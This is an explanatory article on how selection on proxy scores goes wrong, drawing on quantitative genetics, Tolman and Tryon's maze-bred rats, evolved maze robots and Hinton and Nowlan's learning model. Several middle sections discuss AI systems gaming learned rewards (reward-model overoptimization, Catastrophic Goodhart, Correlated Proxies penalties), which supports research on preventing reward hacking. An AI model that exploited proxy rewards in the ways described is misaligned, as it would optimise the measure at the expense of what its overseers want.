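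In that case skill and speed start with a positive genetic covariance, because the gene that raises both varies more than the one that trades skill for speed. A breeder who measured the covariance would expect selection on speed to improve skill, and at first it does. But the helpful gene soon has little further to spread, while the harmful one keeps spreading from a fifth of the copies towards all of them. After nine generations, skill is 0.39 standard deviations below where it started.

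Bohren and colleagues also describe an experiment by Douglas Falconer, who selected one line of mice for growth on a good diet and another for growth on a poor diet, then recorded how well each line grew on the other diet. The genetic correlations inferred from the two lines were 0.67 and 0.65 over the first four generations, but 1.25 and −0.02 over generations 5 to 13. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the original description of the population no longer applied. In fruit flies, however, the results of selecting on wing length and on thorax length agreed well with the correlation in the starting population.

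Bohren and colleagues conclude that predictions of correlated responses become inaccurate much sooner than predictions of direct ones. Every gene that affects a trait adds to its variance, so a change in any one gene may have little effect on the total. Fewer genes contribute to the covariance between two traits, and some may increase it while others reduce it, so a modest change in a few of them can reverse the covariance's sign.

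### Other assumptions

Robertson's identity is exact for the part of a change that selection causes, but the simpler formulas need further assumptions. According to Hajduk and colleagues, the breeder's equation requires that the trait itself, and any genetically correlated traits included in the calculation, cause the differences in reproduction. This assumption is more plausible in artificial selection than in nature, because the breeder's decisions cause those differences.

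The formulas also assume that each additional point of score predicts the same additional amount of skill. This holds for normal distributions but not for a shortcut that an agent either has or lacks. If half the agents have a shortcut worth four points, its variance is again 4. Keeping the best fifth then leaves almost no agents without it, so the shortcut's average contribution to the score rises by about 2 points and average skill by about 0.68. In the next generation nearly everyone has the shortcut, and selection can act on skill almost as well as it did before the shortcut appeared. A shortcut that mutations can keep improving reduces the gain in skill for more generations.

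These gains also assume that offspring inherit skill faithfully, but random changes to a working program more often harm it than help it. If mutation reduces skill by an average of 0.6 points per generation, a gain of 0.99 from selection still raises skill by 0.39. With a gain of 0.57, skill declines by 0.03 per generation. An independent shortcut can therefore cause skill to decline by weakening the selection that maintained it, even if there is no trade-off between the shortcut and skill.

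In a small population, average skill also changes by chance. The average skill of twenty parents would vary by about 0.2 points from one generation to the next even if the experimenter chose them at random. When agents reproduce by copying, as in the maze, all agents with a new shortcut may also descend from the one agent in which it arose. They would then inherit that agent's navigation along with its shortcut, so the two would no longer be independent.

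Walsh treats the same trait in two environments as two correlated traits. For example, navigation in the training maze and navigation in unfamiliar mazes may have a genetic correlation well below 1. If so, even a perfect measure of the first is only a proxy for the second.

### Selecting lucky measurements

Even if no candidate takes a shortcut, the one with the fastest recorded time may just have been lucky. Suppose an experimenter times 100 equally fast programs once each, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percent. The most favourable of the 100 errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the best program will appear about 12.5 percent faster than average. With 1,000 programs, the apparent lead grows to about 16 percent.

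If the programs really do differ in speed, part of the lead is real. Suppose their true speeds, like the timing errors, have a standard deviation of 5 percent. The apparent winner will then look nearly 18 percent faster than average but will really be about 9 percent faster. *Embedded Agency* recommends Bayesian statistics for errors of this kind. Here that means halving the apparent lead, because half the variation in the timings is error. The correction removes the bias from the estimate, but it does not change the ranking if every candidate's timing is equally noisy.

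Repeating the timings can change the ranking. Among 100 equal programs, the fastest one's apparent lead is due to chance. Averaging four timings of each program halves the error and cuts this lead to about 6 percent, but takes 400 runs. Cutting it to 2.5 percent takes 25 timings each, or 2,500 runs. Timing every program once, then running the ten fastest 25 more times each and ranking them on the new timings alone, takes only 350 runs and leaves a chance lead of about 1.5 percent. Timing the winner again removes that too. The final figure must exclude the earlier timings, because the winner was selected partly because they were favourable.

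Whether repeated timings improve the choice itself depends on how many candidates the experimenter keeps. Suppose there is time for 100 runs, new candidates cost nothing, and true skill and noise have equal variance:

| | 100 candidates, timed once | 50 candidates, timed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill gain when keeping twenty parents | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Expected skill of a single winner, above average | 1.77 | 1.84 |

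Testing more candidates is better when breeding from twenty parents, because the lucky errors largely average out across the group. Testing fewer candidates more carefully is slightly better when choosing one program to use.

Repeated timing does not correct for a shortcut, because the shortcut improves every timing. In the example with an independent shortcut, if averaging removed all the noise, the gain in skill would rise from 0.57 to 0.63, but the gain in the shortcut would also rise, from 2.29 to 2.50.

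### The kinds of Goodhart failure

The classification by Manheim and Garrabrant helps to separate problems that call for different remedies.

| What goes wrong | Kind of failure | Does re-timing help? |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate wins through a lucky timing | Regressional | Yes |
| An existing shortcut accounts for part of the score | Regressional, from an ignored cause of the score | No |
| Selection reaches a range where a new shortcut dominates | Extremal | No |
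| An experimenter starves the rats, which run faster but solve no better | Causal | No |
| Competitors find out what the test rewards and prepare for it | Adversarial | No |

Causal failure requires someone to intervene on the system. For example, hungry rats may have scored best before an intervention because the colony's most active learners also ate least, but making every rat hungry would not make the others active learners. Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goals, and maze agents have no goals.

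*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned score, uses "causal" more broadly. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. No one has intervened here, so the case is closer to the fairy-wrens, where something else affected both weight and survival.

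Because each generation descends from the winners of the last, a population can go through several of these failures in turn. For example, lucky agents may win the first rounds and a rare shortcut may spread in later ones. If the experimenter then changes the conditions to restore progress, the change may eliminate any remaining correlation between completion time and skill.

### When stronger selection still helps

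In the example without a shortcut, keeping the best twentieth instead of the best fifth raises the gain in skill from 0.99 to 1.46. But the correlation between score and skill falls from 0.71 in the whole population to 0.42 within the best fifth and 0.35 within the best twentieth. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls a pattern like this benign, because stricter selection still improves the goal even as the score becomes less informative about differences among the winners. A weak correlation among the top candidates therefore doesn't prove that selection has stopped working.

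Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when ever stricter selection on a score keeps raising the expected value of the goal it stands in for. They assume that the score is the sum of the goal and an independent error. If the goal has no upper limit and extreme errors are rare enough, as in a normal distribution, the expected goal grows without limit. If extreme errors are common enough, and sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, the expected goal eventually falls back to the population average.

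*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online discussion of the same work, explains the difference. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 percent of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. A very high total of goal and error is therefore more likely to come from fairly high values of both than from one enormous value. Extreme values are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions. There, a very high total usually comes almost entirely from one of the two, and it comes from error if the errors have the heavier tail.

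Kwa and colleagues call the second outcome catastrophic, but one commenter objects that it only returns the goal to its starting level. Under their assumptions, the goal cannot fall below that level. The trade-off between skill and shortcut produced a decline because it violated the assumption of independence.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough limit on how strict selection should be when errors have thick tails. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole population, keeping a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the strictest selection this rule supports is keeping the top 49 percent. Keeping the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995, and the experimenter who keeps twenty agents of a hundred would need about 0.98. The paper also simulates a recommendation algorithm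 with 100,000 random settings, where the correlation between measure and goal is 0.8. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting available.

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is their weakest assumption. Another commenter in the online discussion calls it implausible, since people usually worry about a proxy because it behaves differently outside the conditions in which they chose it. Even making some errors smaller can do harm. In one example from the discussion, the goal and the error are both normally distributed, except that the error is zero whenever the goal is more than one standard deviation from its mean. Nearly all the extreme scores then come from ordinary candidates, because only they can have a large error. Stronger selection therefore stops improving the goal, although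 it would have kept doing so if the error had the same distribution for every candidate.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* allows goal and error to be correlated. If both are normal, then under strict selection each additional point of score brings about

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

points of the goal, where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The paper proves that the goal keeps rising if a is greater than b. That condition rules out the trade-off. There the goal has a variance of 1, while shortcut and noise together have a variance of 5 and a covariance with the goal of −1.5. The formula gives −0.17, so each additional point of score costs some skill.

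*Correlated Proxies* (2024) limits how far optimisation may go in AI systems that learn from a reward. It starts from a reference policy, a way of acting under which the proxy correlates with the true reward, and penalises the system for reaching situations much more often than that policy does. The paper proves that this can guarantee an improvement in the true reward without measuring it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) makes the penalty's strength proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation under the reference policy. This factor is 0.8 for a correlation of 0.6, 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9, and zero for a perfect proxy, which needs no penalty.

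Kwa and colleagues had shown that a more common penalty, based on KL divergence, can fail when errors have heavy tails, because a system can gain an enormous proxy reward from very rare actions while barely increasing the penalty. The penalty in *Correlated Proxies* is large for such actions. A breeder could do something similar by selecting mildly and remeasuring the correlation every few generations. But a commenter in the online discussion points out that the guarantee is useful mainly when the reference policy is already capable. An experimenter who starts with random agents wants a population very unlike the first one, and a correlation measured in the first generation offers little protection once the population has changed that much.

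## Rats and simulated animals selected on maze performance

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at the University of California, published the first study of selective breeding for maze learning, as Innis notes in *Tolman and Tryon* (1992). In *The Inheritance of Maze-Learning Ability in Rats* (1924), Tolman hoped that breeding would show what the ability consists of. He reasoned that if geneticists could work out how many genes it involves and how rats inherit them, they would also learn which simpler abilities it contains and whether those vary independently.

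### Tolman's pooled score

McClearn (1962), in *The Inheritance of Behavior*, describes how Tolman bred rats selectively for maze performance. Tolman ran 82 rats of varied stock through an enclosed maze and ranked them by a "rough pooling" of their errors, completion times and number of perfect runs. He mated the nine best males with the nine best females to start a "bright" line, and did the same with the worst to start a "dull" one. The offspring of the bright rats clearly did better than those of the dull rats. He then bred the brightest of the bright offspring and the dullest of the dull, this time mating brothers with sisters. In the second generation the gap between the lines narrowed, mainly because the bright line got worse.

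Tolman suspected that his maze was unreliable and that inbreeding might have weakened the rats. An unreliable score slows selection but does not reverse it, although small groups' averages also vary by chance. Inbreeding could explain why the bright line declined, but Tolman had mated siblings in both lines, so the dull rats should have got worse too.

The maze was certainly unreliable. Davis and Tolman (1924), in *A Note on the Correlations Between Two Mazes*, give the figures for the original 82 rats. An error meant going at least a body's length into a blind alley, or retracing more than one section of the true path. A rat's errors on odd-numbered runs correlated only 0.28 with its errors on even-numbered runs. Leaving out the first two runs, which seemed to be largely a matter of chance, raised the correlation to 0.38. A total over all eight remaining runs is more dependable than a total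 over four, and a standard formula estimates by how much:

reliability of the whole = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

A correlation of r = 0.38 gives a reliability of 0.55, so nearly half the variation in the error totals was noise. Extreme runs caused much of it. A rat that made 40 more errors than average on one run was no more likely to do very badly on the next than a rat that made four more than average. When Davis and Tolman recorded only whether each run was better than, equal to or worse than the average, the estimated reliability rose to 0.675.

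### Slow rats and careful rats

Davis and Tolman tested whether rats that scored well in one maze also scored well in another. They gave 21 rats ten daily runs in a maze almost identical to the original and then, after a six-day break, ten more in a different maze. They discarded two rats that failed to reach the food on one or more days. Six of the remaining 19 were older than the rest and had lived through building work during the second maze runs, so the paper gives the results with and without them.

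| Score | Correlation between mazes, 13 rats | Correlation between mazes, all 19 rats |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Perfect runs | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Time | 0.16 | −0.10 |

Of the measures, time was the least consistent from one maze to the other, and unreliable timing was only part of the reason. A rat could be consistently quick in one maze but not in the other. When Davis and Tolman rescored time as coarsely as errors, its estimated reliability within each maze was above 0.7 for the 13 rats, but the correlation between the mazes was only 0.46.

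They explained this with a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two quantities that remains when a third is held constant. Write E for errors, T for time and P for perfect runs. Then

partial correlation of T and P = (r_TP − r_ET × r_EP) ÷ √((1 − r_ET²) × (1 − r_EP²))

For the 13 rats in the second maze, errors had a correlation of 0.58 with time and −0.72 with perfect runs, while the correlation between time and perfect runs was −0.02. With errors held constant, however, the correlation between time and perfect runs was about 0.69, meaning that among rats with similar numbers of errors, slower rats tended to have more perfect runs. This partial correlation was positive in both mazes, in both groups of rats and in Tolman's original study, although it was only about 0.08 for the 13 rats in the first maze.

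Davis and Tolman proposed that errors lengthen completion time, because a rat in a blind alley has to come back out, and that caution lengthens it too. But caution also prevents errors, whereas a fast rat "runs into a blind before he knows it." Whether caution saves time overall depends on how much time each error adds, as in the speed-accuracy trade-off. The fastest rats may be hasty ones if the blind alleys are short and careful ones if they are long.

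The evidence that slower rats were more cautious is limited, because with so few rats the correlations are imprecise. The analysis also holds total errors constant, and of two rats with the same total, the one with more perfect runs must have made its errors in fewer runs. If rats also hesitate when they are badly lost, a rat with a few very bad runs could have both long times and many perfect runs without being cautious. But the low correlations between the mazes do not depend on whether the rats were cautious, and they are reason enough to distrust time as a measure of maze ability.

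### Tryon's error count

After the breeding study, Tolman needed a more dependable maze and had to choose among blind-alley entrances, retracings, time and perfect runs as measures of performance. *The Reliability and Validity of Maze-Measures for Rats* (Tolman and Nyswander, 1927) addressed both problems. Tolman's student Robert Tryon then took over the project. In the first of his *Studies in Individual Differences in Maze Ability* (Tryon, 1930), he argued that researchers had to find out how much of the difference between rats was due to chance before asking how much was hereditary.

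Tolman, Tryon and Jeffress built a maze with an electric recorder that scored each rat's run automatically. A mechanical device delivered the rats into the maze, so nobody handled them there. Tryon also standardised the animals' care and breeding. Hall quotes Tryon's account of these precautions in *The Genetics of Behavior*.

Tryon (1942), in *Individual Differences*, describes the experiment, which he started in 1927 with 142 rats of mixed stock. Each rat made 19 runs for food, one a day, through a maze of T-shaped junctions with 17 blind alleys. Its score was the total number of times it entered a blind alley, and completion time was not counted. In a sample of 141 rats on the same maze, the reliability of the error total was 0.99, compared with Tolman's 0.55. Part of the improvement came from measuring more behaviour, since the maze was longer and each rat ran it more often.

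Tryon mated the brightest rats from the brightest litters with each other, and the dullest from the dullest litters. The two lines differed little in the first generation, then gradually drew apart. McClearn reports that by the seventh generation the worst of the bright rats were about as good as the best of the dull ones. Further selection achieved almost nothing after that, and did not reduce the considerable variation that remained within each line. When Tryon crossed the two lines, the offspring scored between them, and he concluded from this and other evidence that many genes were involved.

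At the University of Minnesota, W. T. Heron ran a parallel experiment with different rats and a different automatic maze, and he too scored errors. *The Inheritance of Maze Learning Ability in Rats* (Heron, 1935) reported the first four generations of a bright and a dull line, and *The Inheritance of Brightness and Dullness in Maze Learning Ability* (Heron, 1941) followed them to the sixteenth. McClearn counts this as a second clear separation of bright and dull lines. Of the three breeding programmes, only Tolman's short one used time, as one of three measures. The well-known "maze-bright" rats were bred by psychologists who had reason to distrust time and selected on errors, a better measure, so they do not show what happens when a breeder selects on completion time alone.

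The bright rats probably also finished sooner. Tryon cited several studies in which total errors and total time correlated at 0.6 to 0.93, but he considered these correlations inflated because making errors takes time. He wanted to test whether fast rats are also accurate by comparing each rat's errors with its running speed on error-free stretches, but he knew of no such data.

Tryon also suggested that another psychologist, McDougall, had unintentionally selected rats for learning. McDougall was testing the Lamarckian idea that offspring inherit what their parents have learned. His rats had to escape from water through a dark alley, because a lighted alley gave them a severe electric shock. Later generations learned to avoid the light much faster, which McDougall took as support for the idea. Tryon pointed out that the rats may have differed in inborn ability, since the scores in one group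 ranged from 90 to 229, and that repeated shocks may have killed the slow learners or made them less fertile. If he was right, the number of errors served as a fitness function, although nobody had chosen it. Tryon offered this as a possible explanation and had no direct evidence of deaths or lost litters.

### What the bright rats had inherited

Tryon recommended describing a score by what the experimenter counts, such as entries into blind alleys in a particular maze over a stated number of trials under stated conditions. The term "maze ability" implies a general capacity to learn all kinds of mazes, which results from a single maze cannot establish.

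Rats that made few errors in Tryon's maze also tended to make few in similar mazes. The sample of 141 rats also ran a second maze with 20 blind alleys, and their errors in the two mazes had a correlation of 0.77. Other laboratories found lower correlations between mazes, from about 0.5 upwards. Researchers at Stanford found correlations of zero between errors in a maze and the time rats took to open a problem box with three treadles, and also between learning a maze and learning to choose a light or a dark passage. All of these measures were reliable, so noise does not explain the zero correlations. Tryon concluded that rats have many separate learning abilities and no general one. Selecting on maze errors would therefore have done little to produce rats that learn well in general.

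Tryon then tried to find out what the skill was by changing the maze after rats had learned it. Turning off the lights barely changed the rats' ranking, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.93 in two groups after correction for measurement error, which suggests that the good performers did not rely on sight. He also tested the theory that a rat learns a maze as a chain of movements, each one triggering the next. Removing four consecutive junctions should have broken the chain, but the error ranking of 76 rats on the rest of the maze still correlated 0.94 with their ranking on the intact maze. Finally, he turned off the lights, covered the maze with a blanket and swapped its sections around, while keeping the short cut created by removing the junctions. The correlation for errors was 0.78 over the first three runs in these conditions. It was 0.95 when the first two runs were left out, as the disturbance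 may have upset or distracted the rats during them.

These results fit Tryon's view that good rats had formed a general sense of the direction and distance of the route. But the results are most informative about rats that had finished learning, and his selection score included all the errors rats made while learning. A rat could make many of those errors because it was frightened or did not care about the food.

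Tests on the selected lines gave some support to that possibility. Krechevsky put 23 bright rats, 23 dull rats and 80 unselected rats into a box with one lighted and one dark passage, and changed the correct passage so that no rule worked. Some rats still kept following the light or the dark, and others kept going to the same side. The bright rats tended to choose by position and the dull ones by light, while the unselected rats were evenly divided. One would expect this if selection in a maze had favoured attention to space. Tryon thought the result needed checking in rats of every level of ability, because comparing the two extremes cannot show how strong the relation is.

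In 1949 Searle gave the two lines a broader set of tests. According to McClearn's summary, the bright rats learned better when rewarded with food, but the dull rats learned better when escaping from water. The bright rats were more active in the maze and less active in running wheels. They showed more emotional disturbance in open spaces, whereas the dull rats reacted to some of the mechanical parts of the maze. Tryon had similarly noticed that the dull rats were more upset in the maze and the bright rats more upset outside it.

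If the dull rats had simply been poor learners, they should also have been worse at escaping from water. Their maze scores could have been low partly because food mattered less to them or because the automatic apparatus frightened them. If the apparatus did frighten them, then Tryon, who had introduced it to keep people from disturbing the rats, was also selecting for tolerance of machinery, which would be a shortcut if the intended skill was learning. An experiment by Tolman and Honzik suggests that appetite was not the whole explanation. Their rats made 11 runs without any food in the maze and then 11 with food at the end. Errors in the two periods correlated 0.67, so many of the rats that did well for food had already done well without it. Tryon allowed that a wish to get out of the maze might have driven them in both periods.

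Searle's results are also hard to interpret because the tests compared one bright line with one dull line, each descended from a few parents. Two such lines will come to differ by chance in traits unrelated to mazes, so a difference in wheel running could have arisen by chance rather than as a correlated response to selection on errors. Hall adds that lines can differ for reasons other than genes, since a mother can affect her young before and after birth, and a whole line may pick up the same parasites.

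Comparing a second pair of selected lines helps identify accidental differences, because chance is unlikely to produce the same one twice. According to Tryon, Heron's bright and dull rats differed somewhat in a maze other than the one used for selection, but not in activity, hunger drive, speed of reaction to shock or brain weight. The differences in activity between Tryon's lines were therefore not an inevitable result of breeding for few errors. However, Heron used a different maze, and selection on it may have favored a different mixture of traits.

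McClearn also mentions a later programme by Thompson (1954), who selected rats on the Hebb-Williams tasks, a series of maze problems of increasing complexity. Rats are less likely to succeed on many problems because of a peculiarity of one layout, and McClearn considers the series closer to a human intelligence test. However, rats that like food or stay calm during a test would still have an advantage on every problem.

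### Rosenthal and Fode's experiment

Experimenters who know which rats are supposed to be bright may treat them differently. In 1963 Rosenthal and Fode told students that some rats were maze-bright and others maze-dull, although they had assigned the labels at random. The supposedly bright rats did slightly better. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an online overview of the breeding work, notes that readers have inferred from this that Tryon's lines might have differed only because he expected them to.

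The overview rejects that interpretation. It notes that Rosenthal and Fode's differences were barely significant even with one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach because they count only differences in the predicted direction. It reports no known replication. The effect was also much smaller than the gap between Tryon's lines. Most importantly, nobody handled Tryon's rats during a run and a machine counted the errors, so the experimenters had little opportunity to influence the rats at the maze.

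Even with an automatic maze, the rats could have been treated differently in their cages, and there is only Tryon's word that care was standard. But his expectations cannot easily explain how the results developed. He knew from the first generation which litters came from bright parents, yet that generation showed hardly any difference. The gap grew over several generations, as it would under selection. The objection applies more strongly to Tolman's original study, because it came before the automatic maze and its clearest result was the immediate difference in the first generation.

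### The deceptive maze

Completion time cannot rank simulated animals when none of them finishes the maze, and distance from the goal is an obvious substitute. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated robots steered through a maze by small evolved neural networks.

Lehman and Stanley's fitness function rewarded a robot for ending its run close to the goal. It measured distance in a straight line, through the walls. In the harder of their two mazes, dead ends led towards the goal, while the real route first led away from it. Suppose the goal is 100 units from the start. One robot drives into a dead end and stops 20 units from the goal. Another takes the first correct turning and runs out of time 110 units away. Selection keeps the first robot, even though the second has found the beginning of the route. The first robot's descendants can improve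 only by going further into the dead end. Lehman and Stanley call such a measure deceptive, because following it leads the search away from the solution.

They compared this with novelty search, which ignores the goal and selects robots for ending up somewhere new. The program compares each robot's final position with those of other robots in the population and with an archive of earlier ones:

novelty = average distance to the k nearest of those positions

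The number k is chosen in advance. The first robot to stop at a dead end scores well, but once a dozen have stopped there, another one scores almost nothing. A robot that stops somewhere new scores higher, even if it is further from the exit. As more robots stop in the places already visited, the search spreads along the corridors and eventually reaches the exit.

In the harder maze, selection for closeness to the goal produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 evolutionary runs. Novelty search succeeded in 39 runs and random selection of parents in 4, so selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better in this maze than selecting at random. In an easier maze, novelty search and selection for closeness always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

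Distance to the goal failed as a measure for a different reason than time did in the rat mazes. It correctly identified robots that had solved the maze but misranked those that had not. No robot gained an advantage from a trick that left it a worse navigator. The distances were already exact, so more accurate measurement could not have helped.

Novelty search succeeded because the walls of the maze limited the number of new places a robot could visit, so exploring all of them led to the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside, and novelty search rarely solved the maze. The successful robots had evolved in a single fixed maze, so they might have failed in another.

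### Simulated flies with shorter lives

A simulation that Viragh self-published in January 2026 bears more directly on completion time. He evolved simulated flies that had to reach food at the end of a course. When each fly lived for 5,000 steps, about half reached the food, and many spun in place. When he cut the lifetime to roughly the length of the course, a larger share reached it, and in some generations every fly did.

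A fly that reaches the food within the shorter lifespan would also have reached it within 5,000 steps, provided that the lifespan changes nothing else. The same flies should therefore have succeeded less often with the shorter lifespan. If the improvement is real, it must come from differences in which flies reproduced or from some other change between the runs.

A long life may have let flies circle for thousands of steps, drift onto the course late and still reach the food, so their offspring inherited the circling and some never stopped. With no steps to spare, only flies that set off at once could reproduce. If this explanation is right, the tight deadline removed a bad habit, but that doesn't show whether the flies became better at finding food. If the food was always in the same place, flying straight ahead may have been enough.

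Other explanations need no effect of the deadline on the flies' behaviour at all:

- Shorter lives take less computing time. If Viragh used the time saved to run more generations, the second population simply had longer to improve.
- If the second run began with flies from the first, they had a head start.
- A single run of evolution can do well because a useful mutation happened to appear early.

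The figures are also not comparable, because "about half" describes the usual result under the long life and "all" describes the best generations under the short one. Suppose each of 20 flies has an 80 percent chance of reaching the food. The chance that all 20 succeed in a given generation is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, but the chance of at least one perfect generation in 200 is about 90 percent. A population can therefore have a few perfect generations even if its usual success rate is well below 100 percent.

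Viragh reports no statistics from repeated runs, so it is uncertain how large the effect is or whether it exists. Repeating both conditions many times from random starting populations would show whether the shorter life makes a consistent difference. To find out what the flies had gained, he could then give both groups the full 5,000 steps and move the food. If the flies bred with short lives only flew straight ahead, they would miss it even with the extra time.

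## How selection for quick solving can remove the need to learn

An animal that has to discover how to solve a task spends part of its completion time learning. Selection can shorten that part in two ways. Later generations may learn faster, or they may be born with more of the answer and so have less to learn. If the food never moves, a fly that heads straight for it from its first step has nothing to learn. McDougall's later rats may have been quicker to learn about the shock, or they may have been born with a stronger dislike of light.

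### Hinton and Nowlan's model

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated organisms whose neural network has 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene comes in three forms, or alleles. Allele 1 makes the connection, allele 0 leaves it out, and allele ? installs a switch that the organism can open or close during its life. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible wirings is useful. By convention, it is the one with all 20 connections, so 1 is always the right allele and 0 the wrong one.

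Organisms learn by guessing. On each of up to 1,000 trials, an organism sets all its undecided switches at random. If this produces the good wiring, the organism recognises it and stops. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed.

The fitness function rewards early success:

fitness = 1 + 19n ÷ 1000

where n is the number of trials left when the organism succeeds. An organism born with the good wiring scores 20, one that finds it on trial 500 scores 10.5, and one that never finds it scores 1. Organisms become parents with a probability proportional to fitness, and each offspring combines genes from two parents. It inherits an undecided gene as undecided, whatever setting the parent discovered.

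The population has 1,000 organisms and no mutation. At the start, a quarter of the alleles are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are undecided, so only about three organisms have no 0. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, estimated that two would succeed, and reported that his simulations agreed. But his calculation assumes ten undecided genes, the average for the whole population. Organisms without a 0 have about 13, so the expected number of successes is only about 0.6.

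Many runs therefore start slowly. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, repeated the simulation and found that organisms with a fitness near 20 typically emerged around generations 5 to 15. They then took over quickly, since nearly all the others had a fitness of 1. Harvey marked the genes of the first successful organism and found that within ten generations, half or more of the population's genes typically came from it.

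### How strongly selection replaces learning

An organism with k undecided switches and no wrong genes has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of success on each trial, so it needs 2ᵏ trials on average. Harvey calculated the expected fitness for each value of k, allowing for the limit of 1,000 trials. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Undecided switches | Average trials needed | Expected fitness | Gain from one more correct gene |
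|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.140 | 58% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.868 | 48% |
| 8 | 256 | 15.233 | 15% |
| 5 | 32 | 19.392 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 19.848 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 19.962 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 20.000 | n/a |

When an organism has ten undecided switches, replacing one with a correct gene raises its fitness by almost half. An organism with three undecided switches uses only about 8 of its 1,000 trials, so its fitness is within 1 percent of the maximum. Selection therefore removes most of the learning quickly but has little effect on the last few switches.

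Going from ten undecided switches to three cuts the average completion time by more than 99 percent. All of this improvement is inborn. The organisms guess exactly as their ancestors did, because the method of learning in this model cannot evolve. An experimenter who saw only the times might wrongly conclude that the organisms had become far better learners.

Even if learning could improve, the score would barely differ between an organism that learned better and one with one more correct gene. An organism with ten undecided switches that never repeated a failed combination would need 512.5 trials on average, while one that guessed at random with nine undecided switches would need 512. Perfect memory can halve the time only once, because a failed trial gives no clue to the right combination, whereas each additional correct gene halves it again.

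The loss would show if the good wiring changed to another one chosen at random. An organism with ten undecided switches would solve about one in 1,640 of these new problems within its 1,000 trials. An organism with three would solve about one in 131,000, because its 17 fixed genes would almost certainly include a wrong one. Its ancestors with ten undecided switches were over a hundred times slower on the old problem but about 80 times more likely to solve a new one.

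### What Hinton and Nowlan wanted to show

Hinton and Nowlan were studying how learning affects evolution, not misleading scores. They wanted to show that learning can guide evolution even though parents do not pass on what they learn. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin had proposed this in 1896. He argued that individuals that can learn a useful behaviour survive and reproduce, so the behaviour can later become inborn through evolution. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. It resembles the Lamarckian idea that McDougall was testing, but needs only ordinary selection.

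Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes and one wrong gene scores no better than one with 20 wrong genes. Learning gives selection partial success to build on, because an organism with 15 correct genes and five undecided ones almost always finds the good wiring, and one with ten of each finds it more often than not. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close. They argue that a learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing a whole new organism, while using far fewer resources.

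Genetic assimilation is the biologist C. H. Waddington's term for the replacement of an acquired trait by an inborn one. Many writers treat it as part of the Baldwin effect, but Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015) distinguish the two in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*. Assimilation can use genetic differences already in the population, whereas the Baldwin effect as first proposed requires new genes. They also found no clear empirical evidence for the Baldwin effect.

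Hinton and Nowlan treat the change from learned to inborn connections as evolution succeeding at a difficult search, but an experimenter who wants better learners would see it as a shortcut, since it can speed up solving without improving learning.

### Why some undecided genes remain

In Hinton and Nowlan's graph, the undecided alleles level off at about 45 percent, which weak selection alone can hardly explain. They argue that there is little pressure to fix the last few connections because a few trials are enough to set them. That is true when three connections are undecided, but 45 percent of 20 genes is nine, and at that point one more correct gene would still raise fitness by 31 percent.

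In Belew's version, the undecided alleles levelled off at about 30 percent, and he expected them to disappear eventually. Harvey ran the model 20 times for 500 generations and ended with between 6 and 20 percent undecided, an average of a little over two genes. He could not explain the much higher figure in the original, though he noted that the graph was drawn by hand and may have been only a rough indication.

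Harvey's own explanation for the remaining undecided alleles is hitch-hiking followed by genetic drift. The first successful organism's genes spread rapidly because the whole combination works, and its undecided alleles hitch-hike, spreading along with the correct ones. Once most of the population descends from that organism, nearly every organism solves the problem in a few trials, so fitness differs very little. Genetic drift, the effect of chance on which alleles become more common, then has a large influence.

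If 30 percent of the organisms have an undecided allele for a gene, and selection doesn't affect that gene, it has a 30 percent chance of ending up undecided in everyone. Selection then has no correct allele left to favour, and without mutation none can appear. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one gene had become undecided throughout the population. The random guessing adds to the effect of chance, because an organism with more undecided genes sometimes finishes first.

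Finding some learning left in a population bred for speed therefore does not show that selection favoured it. In this model, some learning remains because it lowers fitness only slightly and because the first successful organism happened to need it.

### Whether learning really helped evolution

In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue that the original simulation showed only that selection favours organisms able to learn, which they do not find surprising, and did not demonstrate the Baldwin effect. A simulation shows a learned behaviour becoming inborn only if the undecided alleles also disappear. Fontanari and Santos therefore ran the model until either every organism had the correct allele at all 20 genes or the population had permanently lost the correct allele for at least one gene.

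With the original settings, the fully inborn answer took over in 16.7 percent of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. In the remaining runs, the population could no longer evolve it. The estimated chance of the correct genotype taking over without learning was about one in ten million, so learning improved the odds by about six orders of magnitude.

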